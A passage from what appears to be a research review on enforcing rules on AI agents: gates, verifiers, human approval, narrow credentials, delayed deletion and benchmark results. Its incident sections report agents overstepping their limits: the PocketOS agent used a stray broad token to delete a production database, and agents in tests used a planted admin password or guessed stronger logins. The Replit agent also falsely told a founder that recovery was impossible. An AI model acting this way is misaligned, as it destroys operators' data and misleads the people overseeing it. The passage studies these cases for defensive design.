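| Flag every change once, whatever it is | 50.0% |
| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and Kev's questions | 72.0% |

Code accounted for most of the improvement. Adding Kev's questions to the code gained four points, which is only two tasks in a single run. With gpt-oss-120b as the agent, asking it to reconsider every change helped as much as the full gate did, so for that agent the chance to reconsider may have mattered more than the gate's verdict. The researchers estimate that Kev costs 0.17 cents per airline task with GPT-4.1 as the agent, compared with 2.31 cents when GPT-4.1 also acts as the judge.

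### People as approvers

A gate can also send the decision to a person, who may know things that are in neither the policy nor the transcript. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says that a developer answering a coding agent's permission request has to assess both what the operation will do and whether it fits the task they delegated. A prompt that shows only the command may not help much with either. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains, approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

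A useful approval request therefore has to show the effect of the action, such as the lines a file edit would change, or the recipient and amount of a payment next to the user's original request. The approver also needs to know whether the action can be undone. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found previews of changes mainly on file edits, while most approval prompts in production showed a raw command on a single line.

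Even a clear request may get little attention if it is one of hundreds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information, and some reports had both problems. Since the analysis covers only cases that went wrong, it can't show how often approval prevents damage.

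In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these users, 64% said they often did so for at least one type, 36% for access to the internet or outside tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

People who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful with actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did the same, compared with 43% of those who didn't. That gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted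 for how often and how long people had used agents.

Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line view of what changed, less often approved destructive commands or changes to production settings without careful review. This may be because a diff gives them something specific to check, or because cautious people inspect diffs, and the survey can't show which. The answers were also self-reported, and approving a harmless command at a glance isn't necessarily a mistake.

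One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved commands inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what they can reach. Suppose, for illustration, that one prompt in 500 is harmful and that the sandbox removes only harmless ones. Then one in 80 of the remaining prompts would be harmful, so each would deserve more attention. This works only if the sandbox is configured correctly, because a harmful command that it wrongly allows no longer reaches a person.

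In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. A coded rule can detect many of these code changes from the file path. Recognising ambiguity requires a judgement about what the instructions mean, so the agent or a model verifier has to notice it before a person can resolve it.

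### Code for facts, judgement for meaning

Supporters of coded gates and supporters of judgement disagree less about this division than their comparisons suggest. Kang and colleagues say their verifier can work alongside deterministic monitors and human review. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from the scope of their gate.

The airline's database holds most of the facts its cancellation rule depends on. If those facts rule out the cancellation, the gate should refuse it, and no model should override that. If the case depends on insurance, a model can read the customer's explanation and judge whether the policy covers it. It can also judge whether the customer asked to cancel or only asked about the fee. When the model's judgement is uncertain, a member of staff can decide, with the booking record and the customer's own words on the same screen.

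## The case for putting the limit in the tool itself

Code gates, model verifiers and human approvers all leave the airline's cancellation tool unchanged, so it will still carry out a forbidden call that gets past them. Some people would instead change the tool, or the credential a caller must present to it, so that the forbidden call fails for everyone. They see a gate around the agent as only a patch for a badly designed tool. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that cases of agents wiping databases "aren't really agent failures. They're tool failures". He was writing on the blog of Prisma, a database software company, but the best-known case of 2026 gives his argument some support.

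### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. The founder described what happened next (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume on Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which required no confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database along with the backups on the same volume.

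Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

When he asked the agent why, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. As quoted, that rule covered Git commands, not calls to a hosting provider, though the agent acknowledged that deleting a volume was worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the public account doesn't reconstruct the instructions the agent received.

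A hook that searched shell commands for `volumeDelete` would have blocked the call. But Crane writes that he had no idea the token could delete volumes, so he had no reason to write such a hook.

In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees with Crane that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database, but disagrees about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes and each was "effectively root", meaning it had full administrator powers. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but this one had access to the whole account, and the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Both have a point. Railway's tokens can be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but Crane wanted them limited by operation, so that a token for domains could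 only change domains.

Crane believed the backups were gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. By 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

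Users already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour window for deletions through the API. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting the backups too.

The missing delay had already affected another customer. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had used the same API call to remove one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. The post doesn't mention an agent, and a hook in Cursor or Claude Code wouldn't have stopped a call made from an ordinary script.

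In July 2025, the coding platform Replit's agent deleted the production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders, during a code freeze. The agent didn't know that the platform could undo the deletion, and it told the founder that restoring the data was impossible. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) reports that Replit's checkpoints reversed the deletion.

### Narrow credentials

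A narrow credential permits only the operations its holder needs. If PocketOS's token could only have changed domains, Railway would have refused the deletion whether it came from the agent, a tired developer or a thief. A hook to block the same call would have been redundant. Akamai, another hosting provider, requires a separate permission for volumes, `volumes:read_write`, to delete one (Akamai's *Delete a volume*).

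Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much such limits help. They gave four small open models tasks with hidden hazards, such as an urgent request to free disk space, and compared each database's default access with a restricted account. The table shows the share of runs, out of 432 per setting, that permanently lost protected original rows.

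| Database | Default access | Restricted account |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |

On Valkey, nearly all the losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and the restricted account couldn't run them. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, the account couldn't use `DROP TABLE`, which removes a table, or `TRUNCATE`, which empties one. But it could still use `DELETE`, which many applications need, and a `DELETE` without a condition also removes every row. When the database refused a `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE` in the disk-space task, the agent deleted rows from the same table instead in 8 of 36 runs on MySQL and 6 of 36 on PostgreSQL.

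The exact differences are uncertain because Kaya and colleagues chose this measure after seeing their first results, and each database had only about a dozen independent tasks. But the pattern has a clear explanation, since a restricted account prevents the damage only if it lacks permission for the operation that causes it.

The restricted account also has to be the only one the agent can reach. The researchers had planted an administrator's password in a database table. Agents with restricted accounts came across it in 106 runs and used it in 24, mostly to change the database's structure in a way that the task required but their own accounts didn't allow. The PocketOS agent likewise hit an obstacle and found a stronger credential. Giving an agent a token with narrow permissions therefore does little to limit it if it can read a file containing a token with broader ones.

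### Separate environments

Separate environments protect production from work meant only for a test copy. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt the Replit incident as a repository under a code freeze and gave the agent a bug to fix. The project's tests used the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions where the tests used the production database, and in none of the 15 where they used the temporary one.

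This shows that the shared database is enough to cause the damage, even without a reckless command, though it doesn't prove what happened inside Replit, whose logs the researchers couldn't see. The agent only has to run the tests, which good instructions usually tell it to do. A hook that checked the proposed command for deletions would have found none, and a separate database would have made the hook unnecessary.

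PocketOS had a staging environment, but an account-wide token gave access to production from it. Staging and production need separate credentials as well as separate names. Kaya and colleagues kept Valkey's production data in database 0 and its staging data in database 1 on the same server. Every connection starts in database 0, and in 23 runs the agent emptied production with a command meant for staging. A person could easily make the same mistake at a terminal. Giving the agent an account that could reach only database 1 would have prevented these deletions.

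### Preconditions and delayed deletion

Some operations must stay available in production, and for those a tool can check its own preconditions. Akamai refuses to delete a volume that is migrating. Crane suggests a warning when a volume is in use by a named service, and a tool could go further and refuse. Madden's company instead left the reset command out of version 8 of its software.

A check inside the tool covers every caller, and the tool can check the condition and act in one step. A hook runs before the tool, so the state may change between the check and the action. When the tool already checks a condition reliably, a hook that repeats the check only adds an earlier error message.

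But the tool needs some fact that separates a mistake from a legitimate request. antjanlaban's two volumes were attached to the same database at the same path, so a rule against deleting attached volumes would have blocked both the mistake and the needed repair. Asking for the volume's name might not have helped either, since the customer believed they had the right volume. An agent can also type a name into a confirmation box, so Crane wants approval to happen through a channel where the agent can't complete it by itself.

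A delay works even when nobody can recognise the mistake in advance. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the dashboard's version, which Railway built before the PocketOS incident:

1. Railway checks that the user is an administrator and, if the account has two-factor authentication, asks for the second factor.
2. It marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away and emails the administrators.
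3. It waits for someone to cancel. If they do, it clears the mark and restores the volume.
4. If nobody cancels, it destroys the data.

The simplified code that Abdelwahab published also shows how a protection like this can be skipped. The code deletes the volume immediately if the request doesn't ask for a delay, or if the request omits the user or the change number. Callers had to opt in, so the protection failed open, like Meiklejohn's optional permit gate.

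With the delay on every path, anyone who notices an accidental deletion within 48 hours can undo it. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, so he would have had plenty of time. An "are you sure?" hook would have added little protection. The delay doesn't help if nobody notices the mistake until the following week.

The delay also doesn't cover every way of destroying data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported replacing a production volume in May. The reply on Railway's forum was that a deleted volume could be restored but a wiped one could not. The delay can also cause problems. One customer couldn't redeploy a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a resource limit (*Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*). Another, meirelon, saw a volume still listed after deleting it, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept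 repeating it (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could misread the list in the same way, so the tool should return a clear status such as "scheduled for deletion".

### Independent backups

Backups are the only one of these protections that still helps after the data has been lost, whatever the cause, but they work only if the same command, credential or fault can't destroy them too. tlonny had asked Railway about this earlier in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, after regularly wiping test volumes by hand and worrying about wiping production one day. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. It recommends regularly exporting the database to separate storage, so that a copy survives the loss of the volume or project.

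The guide's example creates that storage in the same project. A token for the whole account could probably reach it, so it is safer to keep a copy with another provider, under a credential the agent never sees. Railway also recommends practising a restore and noting how long it takes and how old the copy is. PocketOS had a usable backup, but it was three months old.

A backup stored next to the data is easy to lose, even when the agent follows its instructions. In Kaya and colleagues' tests with default access, 215 of the 392 runs with permanent losses lost only a backup copy of the orders table. In most of these runs, the task told the agent to tidy up production and remove everything outside a list of tables the application used. The backup wasn't on the list, so the agent deleted it. A hook would have needed a way to identify this table as important to prevent the deletion, but with another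 copy stored elsewhere, losing the table would have done little harm.

In a separate test without any model, the researchers ran scripted mistakes against four relational databases. The minimum backup setup that each vendor recommends recovered the protected rows every time. The scripts made their mistakes right after the backup, with no legitimate changes in between, so the test doesn't measure how much recent data a business would lose. On MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by mistake was still there after the restoration. Backups also don't prevent the outage that follows a deletion. A hook that blocked the deletion would have prevented the outage PocketOS's customers had that Saturday.

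### What the operator can't change

The team that runs an agent often doesn't own the tools it uses. Crane could ask Railway for different tokens but couldn't build them himself. In August 2026, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* how to give an agent read-only access to production. The accepted answer was that Railway had no read-only tokens, and it recommended instructing the agent to ask before changing anything, which puts the rule back in the prompt.

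Such an operator can sometimes wrap the provider's tool in a narrower one, but has to build and maintain the wrapper. This small program would hold the broad credential and give the agent only a few functions, such as reading logs, much as the launcher held the password to the computing cluster.

A tool with many customers also can't contain each customer's rules. One team wants a deletion to take effect immediately because it needs the space, and another wants a week to change its mind. The freeze at SaaStr applied to one company for a limited time, so it gave Replit no reason to make its database refuse changes in general. A provider can offer settings for some of these differences, but only for those it anticipates. At the time of the PocketOS incident, Railway's workspace-wide "Guardrails" had two policies, both about public network access rather than deletion.

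Undo is also less reliable for actions that reach outside the system. A manager at the data-security company Rubrik told IT Brew that bank transfers and actions "outside of your four walls of control" are harder to reverse. A payment or email tool can hold a transfer or message for an hour before sending it, but can't reliably recall it afterwards. Narrow credentials don't solve this, because an agent that pays bills needs permission to make payments, and the same permission lets it make a wrong one. Something therefore has to check the recipient and amount before the money leaves.

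### Where to put one rule

A team can place a rule by working through these steps in order and stopping at the first that fits:

1. If the agent never needs the forbidden operation, withhold the permission and keep stronger credentials out of its reach.
2. If it sometimes needs the operation, and the tool has the facts to tell allowed calls from forbidden ones, put the check in the tool or in a program around it. Make the operation reversible where possible.
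3. If the rule depends on facts that only the operator has, such as the current task or a customer's contract, and software can check them, use a hook. A hook is also a reasonable stopgap for a tool the operator can't change.
4. If applying the rule takes judgement, put it in the prompt. If the action is irreversible, have a model verifier or a person check it as well.

"Never delete production data" splits into several rules under this procedure. A coding agent that works in staging never needs to delete a production volume, so the first step covers that case. The team gives the agent a token for staging only and removes broader tokens from every file it can read.

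A customer-service agent may have to delete a customer's record on request. Its developers can give it a function that deletes one record by its number, instead of direct access to the database. The function keeps each deleted record for 30 days and refuses more than, say, 20 deletions a day.

A ban on all deletions during this week's code freeze depends on the team's calendar, which the database doesn't have. A hook can read the calendar and block the delete function until the freeze ends. If other people and programs also have to observe the freeze, the team should suspend the delete permission for the week.

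A request to "clear the old test accounts out of production" is harder, because someone has to decide which accounts are tests. The prompt can tell the agent to list the accounts and wait for a person to approve the list. If the agent and the person both miss a real customer on the list, the function still keeps that customer's record.

The prompt should also tell the agent to stop and report when a tool refuses a call. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent was asked to remove a table, but its account couldn't do so. In 127 of 288 runs, the agent tried to log in under a more powerful identity it had guessed. The databases rejected every attempt. The researchers didn't test whether an instruction would have prevented these attempts, so the team still has to make sure no default administrator password works. The team can check the whole setup by using the agent's own token to try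 to delete an empty volume in production.

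## Do gates reduce violations, and what do they cost the task?

Three research groups ran agents on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks with and without coded gates, which can be put in front of a tool without changing it. The agents had the written policy in their prompts either way. The gates stopped many forbidden changes. With gates, most agents also completed more of the airline tasks, while success on the retail tasks barely changed.

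A gate's refusal can raise the score because the benchmark compares the final database with the one correct outcome. An agent that wrongly cancels a ticket fails the task, but if a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent can still explain the rule to the customer and pass.

### Four handwritten gates

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates from the airline policy. One blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow, and another blocks baggage updates that remove bags or charge the wrong price. A third blocks any change in the number of passengers. The last blocks changes to a record the agent hasn't read during the session. The harness runs the gates in order, and the first one to block a call returns its reason to the agent in place of the tool's result. The gates fail open, meaning that if a gate itself fails, it lets the call through.

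The agent was gpt-4o-mini, and GPT-4.1 played the customer. Without gates, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

The agent succeeded in 105 of 250 runs (42.0%) with the gates and 74 of 250 (29.6%) without them, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). Reddy and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, and success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, a gain of 12.3 points. The similar result makes it unlikely that the first gain came from a lucky set of runs. But both experiments used the same 50 tasks, so the repetition doesn't show how the gates would do on requests their designers hadn't seen.

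The agent also became more consistent. The table gives pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed:

| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gates | 29.6% | 16.8% | 11.6% | 9.2% | 8.0% |
| Four gates | 42.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |

At k = 5, the gates raised the number of tasks solved on every run from four to thirteen. One would expect this if the gates removed a mistake that the agent made on only some runs of a task.

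### Where the gain came from

The gates refused 132 calls, in 83 of the 250 runs. These runs came from 26 of the 50 tasks, and on the other 24 tasks no gate ever refused anything. Splitting the results this way helps to separate the gates' effect from chance:

| Tasks | No gates | Four gates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate refused a call (26) | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 points |
| No gate refused a call (24) | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 points |

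If p is the share of tasks on which a gate fired, the overall gain is

Δ = p × Δ(fired) + (1 − p) × Δ(not fired)

= 0.52 × 19.2 + 0.48 × 5.0 ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points.

The gates can't have caused the 2.4 points, because a gate that allows every call doesn't change the agent's run. They are most likely due to chance, and the confidence interval for the 24 tasks includes zero. Ten points is therefore a better estimate of the gates' effect, although chance also affects the 26 tasks where the gates fired.

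Most of the benefit came from the gate on cancellations. It was especially useful on task 48, in which the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking time from the database, so the customer's lie doesn't affect the result of the check.

The agent can look up the same booking record, so an instruction to trust the record over the customer might have been enough here. Reddy and colleagues go too far in arguing that prompting couldn't have helped, on the grounds that the customer misleads the model about the facts.

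The most important gap in the study is that it didn't test an agent whose prompt forcefully restated the four rules, or one that reviewed each call before making it. Either might have recovered part of the 12.4 points. This is a serious possibility, because a full written procedure fixed nearly all of the library chatbot's lapses.

The refusal message also works as an instruction, as it did with the library chatbot's hooks, which further complicates the comparison. Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from the message by comparing these gates with gates that refuse without giving a reason.

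### Tools that already check

A gate should add nothing if the tool already refuses the forbidden call. Reddy and colleagues tested this on eight retail tasks because the retail tools check many of their own preconditions. Successes fell from 40 of 64 runs without gates to 37 with them. The difference is small enough to be chance, and most of it came from a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

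They also tried the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call functions correctly over several turns. Their gate never fired in 200 entries. The model scored 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, so scores can differ by 1.5 points even when the gate does nothing.

The retail tools enforce some rules themselves, but they don't check whether the customer agreed to a change. An agent can therefore make a change without the customer's agreement and get no error, and other researchers found that agents often did. Reddy and colleagues conclude from the retail result that self-enforcing tools leave no silent failures for a gate to catch, but that is true only of the rules the tools enforce.

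### Counting violations directly

Task success is an incomplete measure of compliance because the benchmark doesn't score every rule. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) searched 1,368 ungated retail runs for unscored violations. In 17 runs, the agent opened product information before authenticating the customer, and 13 of those got full marks. In others, the agent broke the policy by changing an order's address after changing its items, and most of those also passed.

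Yu and colleagues therefore counted violations themselves. Their NOMOS gate enforced ten rules for the airline tasks and five for the retail tasks, all compiled from the benchmark's written policies. They ran every airline task five times and every retail task four times, with and without the gate. The agent was Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware. The same model played the customer.

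If they had counted violations with the gate's own rules, the gate would have looked nearly perfect whatever those rules missed. So they wrote a separate set by hand, with 16 rules for the airline and 11 for retail, and replayed it over the transcripts. The count covers only calls to tools that change data:

| Desk | Gate | Changes executed | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 353 | 234 | 66.3% |
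| Airline | Yes | 116 | 3 | 2.6% |
| Retail | No | 611 | 188 | 30.8% |
| Retail | Yes | 582 | 40 | 6.9% |

More than half of the 40 remaining retail violations were of rules that the gate didn't contain, such as where a refund may go. The count also doesn't cover the whole policy, because requirements missing from both the gate's rules and the checker's are neither enforced nor measured. The checker is independent of the gate's rules, but the same people built both, and both share at least one misreading of the airline policy. Correcting that misreading would lower the ungated airline violation rate only to 63.5%.

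The treatment of confirmation matters much more. Yu and colleagues count one yes per change, so if a customer agrees to a list of three, the second and third are violations. On the more lenient reading, one yes covers the whole list:

| Desk | One yes per change | One yes for the whole list |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% → 2.6% | 36.8% → 2.6% |
| Retail | 30.8% → 6.9% | 13.6% → 5.3% |

Depending on the reading, the gate reduces violations by a factor of 26 or 14 on the airline desk and 4.5 or 2.6 on the retail desk. But nearly half of the ungated airline violations, and more than half of the retail ones, count as violations only on the strict reading. On that reading, an agent breaks the rule by making a second change the customer has just agreed to, which many customers would not consider wrong.

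### Fewer changes

The number of executed airline changes fell by two thirds, from 353 to 116, while the gate refused 226 attempts. A gate that refused everything would leave no violations at all, so a low violation rate isn't enough to show that it works well. It also matters how many permitted changes still went through, which is the number executed minus the violations:

| Desk | Reading | Permitted changes without gate | Permitted changes with gate |
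|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | One yes per change | 119 | 113 |
| Airline | One yes for the list | about 223 | 113 |
| Retail | One yes per change | 423 | 542 |
| Retail | One yes for the list | about 528 | about 551 |

On the strict reading, the airline gate removed almost all the violations and hardly affected permitted changes. On the lenient reading, it also removed about half of the permitted changes. The retail results were better. Permitted changes increased on both readings, probably because the agent asked for confirmation after a refusal and then made the change properly.

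A permitted change isn't always the one the customer wanted, so Yu and colleagues also report safe completion. This is the share of runs that pass the benchmark and contain no violation of the 16 or 11 rules. The table compares it with ordinary task success, using the strict reading of confirmation:

| Desk | Task success | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 39.2% → 47.6% | 32.4% → 47.6% |
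| Retail | 52.4% → 50.2% | 41.0% → 47.8% |

On the retail desk, ordinary success fell slightly with the gate, possibly by chance. Violations occurred in 52 of the 239 successful runs without the gate and 11 of the 229 with it, so safe completion rose by 6.8 points. Almost all of that gain depends on the strict reading. If one yes covers the whole list, safe completion was already 47.1% without the gate, and the gate adds only 0.7 points.

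The gain in safe completion on airline tasks is larger and holds on both readings. The gain in ordinary success on these tasks is less certain for a single run, where the confidence interval just includes zero, but it is clearer when the agent has to succeed in two, three or four runs of the same task.

Even safe completion can give credit to an agent that does very little. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the customer's request, so an agent that refused every request could pass up to 48% of the tasks. Its real score would be somewhat lower, because the benchmark also checks whether the agent gave the customer certain facts. But gpt-4o-mini with Reddy and colleagues' gates and Gemma with the NOMOS gate both scored below 48%.

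When Yu and colleagues tested an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, with the same ten airline rules, its violation rate fell from 86.9% to 7.1% and its task success rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. But the number of changes it executed fell from 413 to 28. At most 28 of its 117 successful runs could have included a change, so the agent changed nothing in at least 89 of them.

An agent that refuses more often would help an airline that had been losing money on improper cancellations, but not a customer who was wrongly denied a change. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a coded check called ToolGuard reduced the number of change tasks that Sonnet 4.6 always solved from 13 to five. A study of gates should therefore report separate results for requests the agent should grant and requests it should refuse.

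### Stronger models

Reddy and colleagues also tested their four gates with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than gpt-4o-mini. Its success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. With five runs per task and no repetition, the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and they present the result only as suggestive. The gates fired on 18 tasks, where success doubled from 33.3% to 66.7%. On the other 32 it fell by 2.5 points. The same sum as before gives

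0.36 × 33.3 − 0.64 × 2.5 ≈ 10.4 points.

Results were worse with the gates on three of the 18 tasks. Reddy and colleagues had chosen the gates using the small model, and they think these losses suggest that the same gates can block too much on a different model.

Palumbo and colleagues ran a larger test of FORGE, a system that expresses the policy in Datalog, a language of logical rules. One rule blocks a booking that includes checked bags unless the customer asked for them. FORGE also records which earlier messages and tool results each action depends on, so a rule can require an earlier approval or lookup. They wrote several dozen rules for each desk and ran all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks four times with three models. Claude Opus 4.5 played the customer.

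| Agent | Airline success | Airline pass^4 | Retail success | Retail pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 72.0% | 88.4% → 89.0% | 77.2% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% → 77.5% | 34.0% → 62.0% | 82.9% → 86.0% | 64.0% → 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% → 81.0% | 76.0% → 68.0% | 87.5% → 87.3% | 74.6% → 77.2% |
| Average | 74.7% → 81.5% | 58.0% → 67.3% | 86.3% → 87.4% | 71.9% → 74.6% |

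GPT-5.2 started at almost the same level as in Reddy and colleagues' experiment and gained 14.5 points, compared with 10.4 in theirs. The gates and the simulated customer differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but the result makes the earlier gain more credible.

Gemini's airline score fell slightly, but FORGE probably wasn't the main reason. It refused a call on only two of Gemini's 50 tasks, and on the other 48, success still fell by 2.6 points and pass^4 by 8.3. GPT-5.2's pass^4 rose by 12.9 points on tasks where FORGE had refused nothing. Since swings this large occur by chance, the average retail gain of 1.1 points is very weak evidence of a real improvement.

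The airline gain of 6.8 points is more convincing because it came from the right tasks. Across the three models, FORGE refused at least one call in 33 of 150 combinations of task and model. Average success in those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, and in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%:

0.22 × 31.1 + 0.78 × 0 ≈ 6.8 points.

An earlier version of the FORGE paper reported a much larger improvement, from 58% to 98%. According to Yu and colleagues, those figures represent 52 and 88 successes in 90 runs on six selected tasks. Reddy and colleagues measured how much such selection can inflate a result. Their gates added 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because they were rich in policy violations, compared with 12.4 on all 50. The small sets show what a gate can do when the agent keeps breaking the rule it enforces, but a company needs results from the full set to estimate the effect on its ordinary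 traffic.

The size of the effect also depends on how often the model tries something forbidden. Reddy and colleagues' gates fired on 52% of the airline tasks with gpt-4o-mini and 36% with GPT-5.2. FORGE blocked a call on 38% of those tasks with GPT-5.2, 24% with Opus 4.5 and 4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these. A gate may add little to the average score of a model that rarely breaks the rules, but it could still be worth keeping for irreversible actions, where one breach in thousands of conversations can do serious harm.

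### What agents do after a refusal

A gate guarantees that a forbidden call doesn't run, but not that the agent completes the task. On task 39 of the airline desk, gpt-4o-mini kept proposing forbidden calls instead of looking for a permitted solution. The gates blocked those calls, and the model failed the task in all five runs.

Stronger models usually completed the task even after a gate refused a call. FORGE refused at least one call in 68 of its 600 airline runs, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68 (76.5%). In the retail runs with a refusal, agents completed the task in 108 of 131 (82.4%). In some of these runs, completing the task may have meant only telling the customer that the airline or shop couldn't do what they asked.

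A refusal is easier to recover from if the agent can do something to satisfy the gate. Palumbo and colleagues show this with MALADE, a system in which several agents search US drug-label data for side effects. The policy requires one agent to get approval before each session with the database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. When FORGE was added, it blocked 40 such queries, and each time the agent followed the refusal message, got approval and tried again. All 15 final answers were correct both with and without FORGE. The extra steps increased the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

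They also describe a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, where FORGE blocks `git push` until a security scan has passed on every recent edit. The agent had added a search feature with an SQL injection flaw, which would let an attacker run database commands through the search box. The agent's own tests passed, but when it tried to push the code, FORGE blocked the push and returned an instruction to run the scanner. The scanner found the flaw, and the agent fixed it, passed the scan and pushed. This was a demonstration rather than a measured comparison, but it shows that a block can lead an agent to a problem it hadn't noticed.

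The checks themselves take very little time. FORGE's checks took a median of under a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the delay comes from the conversation that follows a refusal. With FORGE, the average airline run took 70.7 seconds instead of 67.1 and cost 26.6 cents instead of 25.7. With NOMOS, it took 21.3 seconds instead of 20.1.

### Which violations the gates removed

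The evidence that gates reduce violations is strongest for ineligible changes, especially cancellations. Handwritten gates, compiled rules and FORGE all blocked these changes, with agents ranging from gpt-4o-mini to Claude Opus 4.5.

NOMOS blocked many unconfirmed changes. Missing confirmation accounted for 61% of its refusals on the airline desk and 84% on the retail desk. But the number of such refusals depends heavily on how the gate defines confirmation. FORGE's airline rule accepts a yes from anywhere earlier in the conversation, and its log contains no airline refusals for missing confirmation. FORGE also used stronger models, which may explain part of the difference.

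The evidence on skipped checks, such as changing a record without reading it, comes mainly from FORGE's log. The table groups its refusals by type, and some calls count under more than one:

| What the agent tried to do | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Act without a required lookup, login or consent | 11 | 74 |
| Make an ineligible change or give an unconfirmed reason | 45 | 26 |
| Add an unrequested service or use a wrong payment or refund | 38 | 33 |
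| Submit unchanged items or an incomplete list | 0 | 27 |
| Change an order that an earlier change had locked | 0 | 15 |

In 29 of the 74 retail refusals, the agent hadn't checked whether a product was available, and in 18 it hadn't authenticated the customer. Blocking such a call makes the agent do the check but doesn't always affect the score, because the outcome may be the same either way. The log records breaches of FORGE's own rules, and unlike Yu and colleagues, Palumbo and colleagues had no independent checker to confirm that each refusal was right.

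All the τ²-Bench results come from two customer-service domains, and most of the improvement in task success comes from one of them. Reddy and colleagues looked for another benchmark that would suit their gates but didn't find one. The closest was WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks with permissive tools. Its tasks rarely give an agent a reason to break a rule, and only one of the five gates they tried there fired. The replicated experiment and the direct counts of violations also rely on small or older models. Yu and colleagues haven't released the code for the NOMOS gate, so nobody outside their company can rerun it.

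The customers are also simulated. Palumbo and colleagues had to change the simulated customer's instructions in both conditions because it sometimes approved an action and then ended the conversation before the agent had carried it out. A simulated customer will also confirm the same booking a second time without complaint. A person might get annoyed and hang up, and none of these experiments measures that effect.

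## Can written rules be turned into correct gates?

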